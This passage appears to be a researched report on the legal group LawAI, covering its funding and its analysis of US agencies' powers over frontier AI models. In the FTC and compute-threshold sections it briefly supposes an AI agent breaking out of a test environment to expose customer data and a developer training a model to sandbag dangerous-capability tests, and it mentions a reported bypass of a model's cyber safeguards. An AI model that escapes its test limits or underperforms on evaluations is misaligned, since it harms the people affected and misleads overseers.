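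The other possible explanation is that the group's reputation and donors led it to AI. By July 2022 it had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum, about three times the combined total from the two other funders listed there. After FTX collapsed, the group acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers, some of which had recently cut back. It was seeking at least $1.1 million to continue at the same size for another year. Donors and close collaborators could ask for a private version of the review with confidential updates, so the published reasons may be incomplete.

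Reputation clearly mattered, because the group listed it among its reasons. This is consistent with the first reading, since a method for choosing useful work should consider whether anyone will listen. It is harder to tell whether money mattered. The group needed new donors, which gave it a motive to choose a subject they would pay for, but nothing in the review shows that a donor asked for the change. If the group had only wanted to please the effective altruist funders it still depended on, it might have kept more longtermist language.

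It is harder to explain why the group stopped working on pandemics. Neither the reaction to FTX nor diminishing returns from work on future generations gave it a reason to stop, because laboratory safety is a concrete problem that people can care about without being longtermists. The group had also made progress. Laurens Prins, its head of legal strategies, had interviewed and surveyed experts on biological risk and was writing a report on which legal measures to prioritise.

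Shorter AI timelines justify moving effort from pandemics to AI, and a team with fewer than seven full-time staff could reasonably decide to concentrate on one subject. But the review argued only for a greater focus on AI. The group later decided to work on AI exclusively, and the brief account on LawAI's About page doesn't explain why the group stopped working on biological risk entirely.

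## Who paid for the work

Open Philanthropy's published grants to LawAI total $279,000, or about 2.5% of the group's revenue from 2020 to 2024, which is weak support for the common description of LawAI as Open Philanthropy-funded. In 2024 LawAI also received about $5 million through a charity that passes on donors' money without naming them. If that money came from Open Philanthropy's main funders, their share of that revenue would be close to half.

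### Three grants in 2023

All three published grants to the group came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 2023, when the group was still called the Legal Priorities Project. Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project* lists $34,000 in February for research into whether lawsuits in South Asian courts could help protect animals, prevent pandemics or make AI safer. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* lists $170,000 in June for general support and $75,000 in August for the summer research fellowship. The funder does not seem to have published a later grant to the group under either name.

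The three grants probably mattered more than their total suggests. In 2023, after FTX collapsed, the group's revenue fell by a third and it spent more than it took in. The grants would have covered about three months of its spending that year. Open Philanthropy had invited applications from people and organisations that lost support from FTX's Future Fund. The $170,000 grant may have been part of that effort, although its description doesn't mention FTX.

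The group's own accounts do not explain why it stopped working on biological risk. Open Philanthropy's description said the group worked on existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats, so this funder, at least, does not seem to have been paying it to drop biosecurity.

### Revenue and spending

The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which reproduces data from the charity's tax returns. The 2025 figure comes from LawAI's annual report, which gives expenses but not revenue.

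| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Fees for services | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $0 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $0 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $0 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $92,650 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $151,273 | $6,023,466 |
| 2025 | – | About $5.1 million | – | – |

The three grants total $279,000, or 2.5% of the group's $11,181,672 in revenue over the five years. They made up at most 29% of its 2023 revenue, and less if it recorded the $75,000 grant in a later year. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a profile compiled from funders' tax returns, lists that grant under 2024, though this may only reflect Good Ventures' financial year, which runs from July to June.

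The group's net assets fell by about $502,000 in 2023, but the year's deficit explains only $153,000 of that. The remaining $348,000 or so could be a correction to earlier accounts or money that the group gave back. FTX's new management asked recipients of its donations to return them, but the summary figures don't show whether this group did.

LawAI took in more than twice as much money in 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and saved most of it. In 2025 it spent about two and a half times as much as in 2024, 71% of it on staff. It expects to grow its staff by half in both 2026 and 2027. If spending grows at the same rate, LawAI will need about $7.7 million in 2026 and $11.5 million in 2027, so its savings won't last long.

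### Donors before 2024

Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, seems to have been the early donor behind the 2020 launch. He gave on the advice of Effective Giving, an organisation that helps wealthy people choose charities. He could have given at most $156,499 in 2020, the group's total revenue for that year.

Delo's money was separate from Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky (2019) announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Open Philanthropy and Delo would fund grants together, but Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan after Delo faced legal charges. According to a later note on the announcement, Open Philanthropy never received any money from him.

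By July 2022 the group had also received over $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum, and over $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Most of the money that the first fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The money from Effective Altruism Funds is probably the $135,000 that Grantable lists for 2021 from Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects.

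According to the EA Forum, the Future Fund gave nearly $1.2 million, over four times the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants. The fund opened and closed in 2022, so if it paid the full amount, it supplied about four-fifths of the group's revenue that year. For the period before 2024, "FTX-funded" would be a more accurate label than "Open Philanthropy-funded".

### About $5 million from an unnamed source

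Grantable lists a 2024 grant of $4,974,689 from National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that runs donor-advised funds. It is by far the largest known gift to the group and made up about 65% of its contributions that year.

A donor-advised fund hides the source of a grant from the public. Suppose a software founder gives the trust $5 million in shares and gets her tax deduction immediately. The trust now owns the money, but it keeps an account for her and lets her recommend grants from it. She recommends $1 million for LawAI, and the trust checks that LawAI is a charity and pays. The trust's tax return lists the grant as its own, and the public copy of LawAI's return leaves out contributors' names. LawAI probably knows who she is, unless she asked to stay anonymous.

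The trust also reports one total for each recipient, so the $4,974,689 could combine gifts from several people. Its return lists the purpose of the LawAI grant as "international", but these purpose labels are nearly useless. Among the trust's more recent grants, as listed in Kindora's *National Philanthropic Trust*, the Metropolitan Opera's is also labeled "international" and the Against Malaria Foundation's is labeled "education".

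Grantable takes its data from other organisations' returns, so the figure needs checking against LawAI's own. LawAI reported $7,701,541 in contributions for 2024, enough to include a gift of this size. Its revenue for the four earlier years totalled only $3.3 million, so the money can't have arrived much earlier. The amount is plausible, but LawAI's return is not enough to confirm who paid it.

Some of the money from National Philanthropic Trust may have come from Open Philanthropy's funders. Donor-advised funds are among the most common ways of paying the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, according to its *Governance*. Grantable lists a $34,000 payment from the trust to the group in 2023, the year Open Philanthropy announced its litigation grant for the same amount. The two are probably the same money, which would mean that at least one Open Philanthropy grant reached the group through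 the trust.

The evidence against Open Philanthropy's involvement is that it published a page about a $34,000 grant but apparently nothing about one nearly 150 times larger. The trust also serves many donors. Kindora lists more than 49,000 grants from it to American recipients, including $50 million in 2026 to Coefficient Giving Advisors, an affiliate of the renamed Open Philanthropy, and about $79 million to Founders Pledge, another of LawAI's supporters. A donor with an account at the trust could easily have come to LawAI through either organization or neither.

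In its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, Good Ventures reported that it gave no money from July 2022 to June 2023 to a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders could direct. That period includes the month of the $34,000 grant but not 2024. The answer also does not rule out that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz put their own money into such a fund directly.

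If the whole $4,974,689 came from Open Philanthropy's funders, their total would be about $5.25 million, or 47% of the group's five-year revenue. Without a named donor, outsiders can't tell whether the right figure is 2.5%, 47% or something in between. It could even be higher, because about $2.4 million of the 2024 contributions has no known source. The other 2024 grants that Grantable lists total only $335,000: $245,000 from Vanguard Charitable, which also runs donor-advised funds; the $75,000 from Good Ventures; and $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, for research on global governance institutions.

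Some of the untraced money may have come from Founders Pledge, whose members are mostly entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity. Founders Pledge lists LawAI as a recipient in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* but doesn't give an amount. It recommends LawAI to other donors because legislators need legal expertise to write AI rules that are precise and can survive a challenge in court. It also thinks LawAI could use considerably more money.

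LawAI's *Support Us* page directs potential donors to Founders Pledge's recommendation. The recommendation offers little evidence of results. Founders Pledge writes that LawAI's trainees have reached influential positions and that its guidance has been valuable to legislators, but doesn't name a trainee or a law.

### Consulting income

In its review of 2022, the Legal Priorities Project was already discussing paid research, mainly for organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It earned $92,650 from services in 2023, nearly 10% of its revenue, and $151,273 in 2024, only 1.9% of its revenue. The two years' fees come to $243,923, almost as much as the three Open Philanthropy grants.

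LawAI's clients include companies, and it does not publish a list of them and their payments. An AI developer that pays for legal advice could hope for friendlier research, but clients had little financial influence over LawAI in 2024 because their total fees came to less than a month of its spending.

### Whether the donors shape the conclusions

LawAI asks for donations so that it can stay "independent of commercial or political influences". Its tax filings mostly support the claim of commercial independence, but two of its five directors, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI when the group published its 2022 review. They served together from March 2022 until both left the board in September 2023, and ProPublica lists no pay for either from the group in those years. None of the four directors named in the 2025 annual report works for an AI company.

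Critics of effective altruism's role in AI policy have a different worry, which is that a few rich donors from one movement decide which questions experts work on. If those donors pay ten lawyers to study human extinction and none to study software that cheats workers out of wages, legislators will hear a lot more about extinction, even if the donors don't dictate any conclusions and the lawyers are honest.

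The three funders that the EA Forum listed for the Legal Priorities Project in 2022 were all part of effective altruism or close to it. By the end of that year, the group had applied for 14 grants. Funders had approved ten in full and three in part, and one was still pending. The lack of refusals may mean the group was very good, but it may also mean it was applying to people who already shared its views.

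Open Philanthropy has also given larger sums to other groups in the same small field. In May 2017, three years before the Legal Priorities Project's launch, it recommended $1,536,222 for the UCLA School of Law, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*. Professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to publish research on AI governance and hold meetings. The Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works to build the academic field of AI law, received $846,265 from Open Philanthropy for its running costs and activities.

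The published grants to the Legal Priorities Project are about a tenth of the $2.66 million that the three recipients received. This weakens the idea that LawAI was the funder's main project in AI law. But it strengthens the critics' broader point, because a legislator who consulted all three might think she had heard from three unconnected sources. Helen Toner, who handled the UCLA grant for Open Philanthropy, also spoke to LawAI's summer fellows in 2025.

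A defender can answer that somebody has to pay for this research, and that the most likely alternative is the AI industry, which has a more direct interest in the results. The Legal Priorities Project wrote in its review that neglected subjects have few funders almost by definition. Legal analysis is also easier to check than many kinds of policy advice. If LawAI argues that an agency lacks the power to regulate AI models, other lawyers can read the statute, and a court may eventually decide.

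This answer works well for individual conclusions but not for the choice of subject, the critics' main complaint, because no court will rule on whether LawAI should have studied wage theft instead. A wider range of donors would help more. The group wrote in 2023 that it wanted to avoid depending on a handful of major donors, or even on one. A year later, a single intermediary supplied about two-thirds of its contributions. If one person was behind that money, the group had the dependence it wanted to avoid.

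LawAI could settle much of this by naming its largest donors and publishing what they gave. Donors often have harmless reasons for staying anonymous, such as avoiding a flood of requests, and giving through a donor-advised fund is legal and common. But LawAI advises governments on how to regulate a very rich industry, and its annual report for 2025 thanks foundations and individual donors without naming any.

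## What US agencies can already do about frontier models

LawAI's work on the existing powers of US agencies is the easiest part of its output to check, because its researchers interpret published statutes and sometimes predict how the government will use them. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock, Van Arsdale, Winter, Arnold and Maas asked whether the government could control frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, without a new law.

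They had in mind a complete system in which the government would track and license both advanced chips and the training of frontier models, and license the models' release. They concluded that existing law doesn't support this, and they thought Congress should nearly always have a say in a programme of that size. But a new statute might be years away, so they went through every law that could plausibly supply part of the system, deliberately including some long shots. They estimated how likely the government was to use each one, but not whether a court would uphold the use, since that would depend on how an agency went about it.

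The table shows whether an agency could use each of the main laws to make a developer report a training run, make it get approval before release, or stop a deployment. The answers follow LawAI's analysis except where later events have made it outdated.

| Law | What it allows | Report a training run? | Approval before release? | Stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information from industry; steering contracts and materials towards national defence | Probably yes | Only indirectly, by rationing chips; never tried | Doubtful |
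| Export control law | Requiring licences for exports, including some disclosures to foreigners inside the US | Only as part of a licence application | For foreign users, on a disputed reading | For foreign users; done in June 2026, on a disputed reading |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Regulating or blocking dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | Mainly for foreign customers of US cloud companies | For foreign sales; doubtful | For foreign sales; doubtful |
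| Procurement Act | Setting conditions on federal contracts | Contractors only | Contractors only | No, but it can end the contract |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Investigating companies and suing over unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, on demand | Only under a settlement | Through a lawsuit or settlement |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing certain electronic devices in an emergency | No | Doubtful | Conceivably; never tried |
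| Atomic Energy Act | Restricting data about nuclear weapons | No | Doubtful, and only with new rules | By court order; doubtful |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Suing people who knowingly help to make such weapons | No | No | By court order; doubtful |

Only the first question gets a fairly firm yes. No law in the table gives an agency general power to approve a model before Americans can use it.

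### The Defense Production Act and the reporting rule

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. It has since widened the act's definition of national defence to include energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Most of the act's powers concern production, allowing the president to make companies fill certain orders first, allocate scarce materials and subsidise factories.

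Section 705 lets the president obtain the information he considers necessary to administer the act, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, including a survey of the AI industry in 1994.

In October 2023 President Biden put section 705 to a new use with Executive Order 14110, which required Commerce to collect regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for very capable general-purpose models with security risks. The reports had to cover training runs, the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Boak (2024) covered the start of the reporting in January 2024 in *AI companies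 to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The public learned little about what Commerce asked, which Charlie Bullock later described as a single survey of selected companies.

BIS proposed a permanent version in September 2024. According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a company planning a large enough training run in the next six months would have to tell BIS in a quarterly report. BIS would then send the company questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions would have to cover red-teaming and the protection of weights but could go well beyond them. A company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties. The Department of Commerce (2024) expected to update the technical conditions that determined which models the rule covered.

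Critics said that Biden was using a wartime production law to regulate a civilian industry in peacetime. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made this argument in its comment on the rule. President George H.W. Bush raised a similar objection in 1992, when he complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners.

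A narrower version of the objection is stronger. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Defense Production Act, and past surveys measured whether an industry could supply what the country needed, whereas red-teaming results mostly concern whether a product is dangerous. BIS answered that the armed forces might soon build these models into military equipment and cybersecurity software, so their reliability was a defence matter.

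Bullock thought the rule's opponents had a reasonable case on policy but a weak one on the law. The act doesn't limit surveys to a single occasion, and he cited presidents of both parties who had used it for other purposes, such as getting natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American chip companies. Those presidents relied on other parts of the act, so the examples are weaker evidence than the wording of section 705, which leaves the choice of information to the president "in his discretion". James Baker, a former federal judge whom Bullock quotes, also considered the section clear and strong, though in 2021 he had predicted that using it on AI companies would bring "challenge and controversy".

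The companies most likely to sue did not object to the basic idea. Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of four times and to allow more time for answers. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how the government could use the answers. Bullock concluded in October 2024 that a lawsuit was unlikely and that BIS would probably adopt an amended rule soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

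Donald Trump won the election in November and revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, according to a 2026 article from the legal news service Mondaq. Bullock had named this as the main danger, but a few weeks before the close election he still thought the rule would probably be adopted. No final rule seems to have followed, and his legal argument never reached a court.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not repeal section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so another president could bring back the reporting requirement with a new order and a new rule. But Congress has to renew the act regularly. The 2019 extension ran only until September 2025, so a new requirement would depend on a later extension.

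LawAI's survey also considered whether the government could use the act to license models, by giving scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions or by ordering companies that did not to do different work first. The survey called this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Biden administration never used the power to allocate materials. Agencies used the power to prioritise orders to get more masks and ventilators made, and using the same law to slow an industry down would be much harder to defend.

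### Export controls and the order against Anthropic

BIS also administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The control list has more than 3,000 items. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, the law may treat this as an export to the colleague's home country.

BIS can act quickly under these rules by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule and invite comments first. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia with immediate effect.

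LawAI researchers asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security could use export controls to stop a developer from publishing a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons. They thought the main obstacle was the First Amendment. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that kept people from publishing encryption software, because source code can be protected speech. The researchers thought the government would have a better case for restricting model weights, which instruct a computer but mean nothing to a human reader. They also noted that the regulations generally exempt anything already available to the public. They thought new uses of export controls on AI were likely in the near future.

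This forecast came true in June 2026, in a case quite different from their example. On 12 June Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans, probably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

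Bloomberg published the order, an "is informed" letter, four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why its legal basis is uncertain. If a French tourist in Boston asks Fable 5 to check some code, this can be an export to France only if Anthropic "released" technology to her. She sees the answer but not the model's weights or design. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

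Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the regulations don't count showing a foreigner the finished program as an export of this kind. The letter is also weak because it cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

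A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Its case is harder than a challenge to an ordinary regulation, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge might agree that Commerce misread the word "release" but doubt that the court can intervene.

LawAI was right about the agency and the kind of letter, but expected the main fight to be over free speech. Its examples involved a developer publishing a model, not users sending questions to one that stays on the company's servers. The dispute over the Anthropic order has been mostly about what counts as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as a fairly routine tool for chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

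In November 2026 BIS took a more cautious route with a new rule (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent out more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule avoids the argument over whether remote access is an export, because the licence applies to chips, which are plainly goods. It restricts Chinese developers' training runs abroad but doesn't cover American companies that train their models in the United States.

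### Emergencies and federal contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions with foreign countries and nationals after declaring an emergency that comes largely from abroad. By LawAI's count, presidents have relied mainly on this act in 65 of the 71 emergencies since 1976.

Biden's order applied the act to cloud computing. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a model useful for cyberattacks. This was much less controversial than the reporting duty for developers. LawAI's authors thought the act could support further rules, such as requiring American companies to pass a safety evaluation before selling AI subscriptions abroad.

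The act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that phrase covers model weights or a chatbot's answers. It also gives the president no power over a company that deals only with Americans. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act is an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order than export law.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is not limited to foreign dealings. It lets the president, in an emergency, close or seize devices that emit radio waves in a certain range and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Read literally, this might cover most of the computers in a data centre, though a judge would have to accept that reading of a provision about radio beacons. No president has used the power, and LawAI's researchers thought none was likely to use it on AI.

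Weapons laws offer other ways to stop a release through the courts. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, and an advanced model might derive such data from public sources. The laws on biological and chemical weapons let the government ask a court to stop someone from knowingly helping to make them. The knowledge requirement gives developers a reason not to test their models, because a developer whose tests showed that its model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would be easier to sue than one that never ran the tests. LawAI's researchers found no precedent for such a suit and thought the laws were unlikely to be used this way.

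Federal contracts are a more practical tool. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policy, and the government already requires contractors that sell it refrigerators to report on ozone-depleting chemicals. A similar clause could require AI companies with federal contracts to report training runs or get an outside audit before releasing a model. A company could avoid these conditions by giving up its federal contracts, unless the government also barred its contractors from dealing with companies that refused the conditions. LawAI's researchers thought that even with that restriction, the policy would probably survive in court.

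They may have been too confident. Courts usually require only a reasonably close connection between a condition and efficient purchasing. But several federal appeals courts blocked Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they did not think the Procurement Act authorised it. A ban on releasing unapproved models to the public seems at least as far from efficient purchasing as a vaccine requirement that keeps contractors' staff at work.

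### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important.

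LawAI's authors saw the commission's work on data security as an example for regulating AI. No general federal statute set rules for how companies should protect customers' data, so the commission sued companies with poor security, arguing that their practices were unfair. Most settled and agreed to better practices and outside audits. Some also had to delete AI models they had built with illegally collected data. The commission could treat careless AI development the same way, one company at a time. LawAI's authors considered this a stopgap. They thought the commission was unlikely to use it for licensing but somewhat likely to collect information about how companies develop models.

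They were broadly right about the information. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, and Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, was first to report that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also planned to question senior executives under oath.

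LawAI's authors had expected the commission to use general industry studies, which don't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. It instead issued subpoenas about possible violations of consumer law, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In 2024 the authors had also seen little sign that the commission wanted a larger role in AI safety, but that assessment was out of date two years later.

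It is less clear what the commission could do with the documents. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into a shop's website during a security test and exposes the addresses of 50,000 customers. The customers could not have avoided this and may never have heard of the AI company. But the company could argue that exposed addresses are not a substantial injury, or that testing agents makes everyone safer. The commission would have a simpler case if the company had advertised that its agents couldn't leave the test environment, because it could call that claim deceptive. Neither the unfairness theory nor the deception theory fits a model that helps someone build a weapon, and LawAI's authors quote commentators who call the unfairness power an "awkward tool" for such risks.

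### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

Courts now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, since *Loper Bright* ended the deference they gave agencies under *Chevron*. A month before the ruling, Bullock (2024) discussed the likely effects of ending that deference in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* As an example, he described a case about the Department of Energy's power to set standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that a three-horsepower motor isn't small, but the department won because the court deferred to its reading. He thought such challenges would succeed more often without *Chevron*.

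Bullock predicted that agencies would issue fewer and more timid regulations, and thought the effect would be worse for AI than for most fields. Courts had given agencies the most deference on fast-changing technical subjects, and the FTC Act wording that agencies would apply to chatbots dates from 1938.

Other lawyers expected a smaller effect. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, agreed that the ruling had significantly changed the law but warned against overstating the change. The law firm McCarter & English pointed out that agencies keep their fact-finding role and the powers Congress has clearly delegated to them. It also quoted the Supreme Court's response to arguments like Bullock's, which was that a technical ambiguity doesn't mean Congress gave the agency the last word.

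Each view seems right about different statutes. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act explicitly gives the president discretion, so *Loper Bright* probably changes little there. The Anthropic order depends on the meaning of "release", which judges now interpret themselves, if they can consider the question at all. Crowell & Moring (2024) called *Loper Bright* nonpartisan because later administrations with other priorities must meet the same standard. In AI policy, it would have limited Biden's agencies first, and it now limits Trump's.

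The three questions in the table differ more sharply under the major questions doctrine. Requiring companies to send BIS a few emails every quarter costs them little, although the requirement was politically controversial and a new use of the statute. Deciding which models a whole industry may sell would be expensive, controversial and new. An agency that claimed such a power under a 1950 production law or a 1934 radio law would probably lose in court. An individual FTC lawsuit is legally safer, since the commission has always worked case by case. Courts disagree about whether the doctrine applies to the president as it does to agencies, which matters for laws that give him powers directly.

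A licensing system could also raise constitutional problems. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists free speech claims, administrative law and the right to fair procedure, which approval requirements may put at issue, among the legal risks for American AI rules. A developer would want to know why an agency had refused its model and to have a chance to respond. Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detailed written reasons shows how this might come up.

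### A voluntary system with some pressure behind it

Ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with the same three questions without relying on any of these statutes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order asks officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version because of worries about American competitiveness. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explained that the National Security Agency will run classified tests. Another firm, Alston & Bird, stressed that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements.

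Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result de facto licensing. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. His label is an exaggeration if a company can decline without consequences. But a company that declines knows that Commerce can send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and that few people will see the letter unless someone leaks it. The voluntary system therefore gets some of its force from an export power that may not survive a lawsuit.

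LawAI researchers had suggested something similar in 2024. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits. Developers could use it to share safety information, adopt common standards or agree to slow their training runs. The researchers thought this could amount to a kind of voluntary licensing. Trump's framework is an arrangement between each company and the government, so it doesn't give competitors antitrust protection if they want to coordinate with each other.

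Experts still disagree about how far agencies should stretch old laws. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the group Governing for Impact wanted agencies to use "every tool at their disposal" on AI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation opposed even the reporting rule. LawAI's authors were between the two, defending the reporting duty but doubting most of the legal routes they had found for licensing models. The Anthropic order supports their caution. Commerce got its way within a day, but it did so by stretching a rule about military intelligence to cover a tourist's questions.

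A new statute could give agencies clearer powers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But a month later, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any legislation was unclear. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' control of the subject.

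## Drafting frontier AI legislation: definitions and thresholds

A statute on frontier models would have to specify which models it covers, and LawAI offers to help legislators write such text. According to its consulting page, it offers to turn clients' policy ideas into model laws and regulations, check proposed text for legal problems and loopholes, and brief legislative staff on legal questions. Its recent work includes editing state and federal AI bills and writing memos on how to update AI rules quickly.

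LawAI doesn't name the bills it has advised on, so outsiders can't credit it with any particular one. The California legislature's analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. Legal consultants normally keep their advice confidential, so LawAI may still have advised one of the sponsors or a legislator's office.

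### Statute or agency

The phrase "frontier model" has no settled meaning. If a law used it without a definition, some companies would spend money on rules that didn't apply to them, and others would break the law by accident. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock, Van Arsdale, Arnold et al., 2024) compares definitions written by legislatures with those written by agencies. A legislature's definition is slow to pass, but courts have fewer grounds for striking it down. An agency has more technical expertise and can change its rules more easily, but it can only do what a statute allows. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) describes the usual solution, in which Congress sets the scope and an agency fills in the details.

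Export controls on supercomputers show why legal definitions should be easy to update. In the 1990s the US government defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years.

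An agency normally has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of major rules usually adds several more months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it restricted sales of AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process in the statute or set a deadline.

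Deciding how much freedom to give the agency is harder. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency is safest when Congress has explicitly told it to define a term. But permission to adjust a compute threshold may not let the agency switch to another measure, and even broader permission might not be enough. Bullock and his co-authors imagine a law that lets BIS set the "technical conditions" under which a model needs a licence. BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years, and then someone invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little compute. If BIS adds a capability test to cover it, a court could invoke the major questions doctrine and hold that Congress never clearly authorised the expansion.

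A very broad permission could also conflict with the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to agencies. The risk is currently small. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935, and it accepts any statute that gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. But Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions.

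A drafter could reduce both risks with a clause like this: "The Secretary shall define 'frontier model' by training compute, measured capabilities or any other technical measure, and shall include only the most capable models of the time." The list of measures would make it harder to claim that Congress hadn't authorised a capability test, and the limit to the most capable models would give the agency a principle to follow.

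### Why lawmakers use compute

Most legal definitions of a frontier model rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The interim threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110 was 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10^25.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give practical reasons for using compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute generally make fewer errors and can do more. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and an outsider can check it afterwards, for example from the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because reaching it costs millions of dollars.

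Tests of a model's capabilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are hard to use to define what a law covers. Nobody can run them until the model exists. Evaluators have no standard method, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities. Tests can reveal a capability but rarely prove that a model lacks one.

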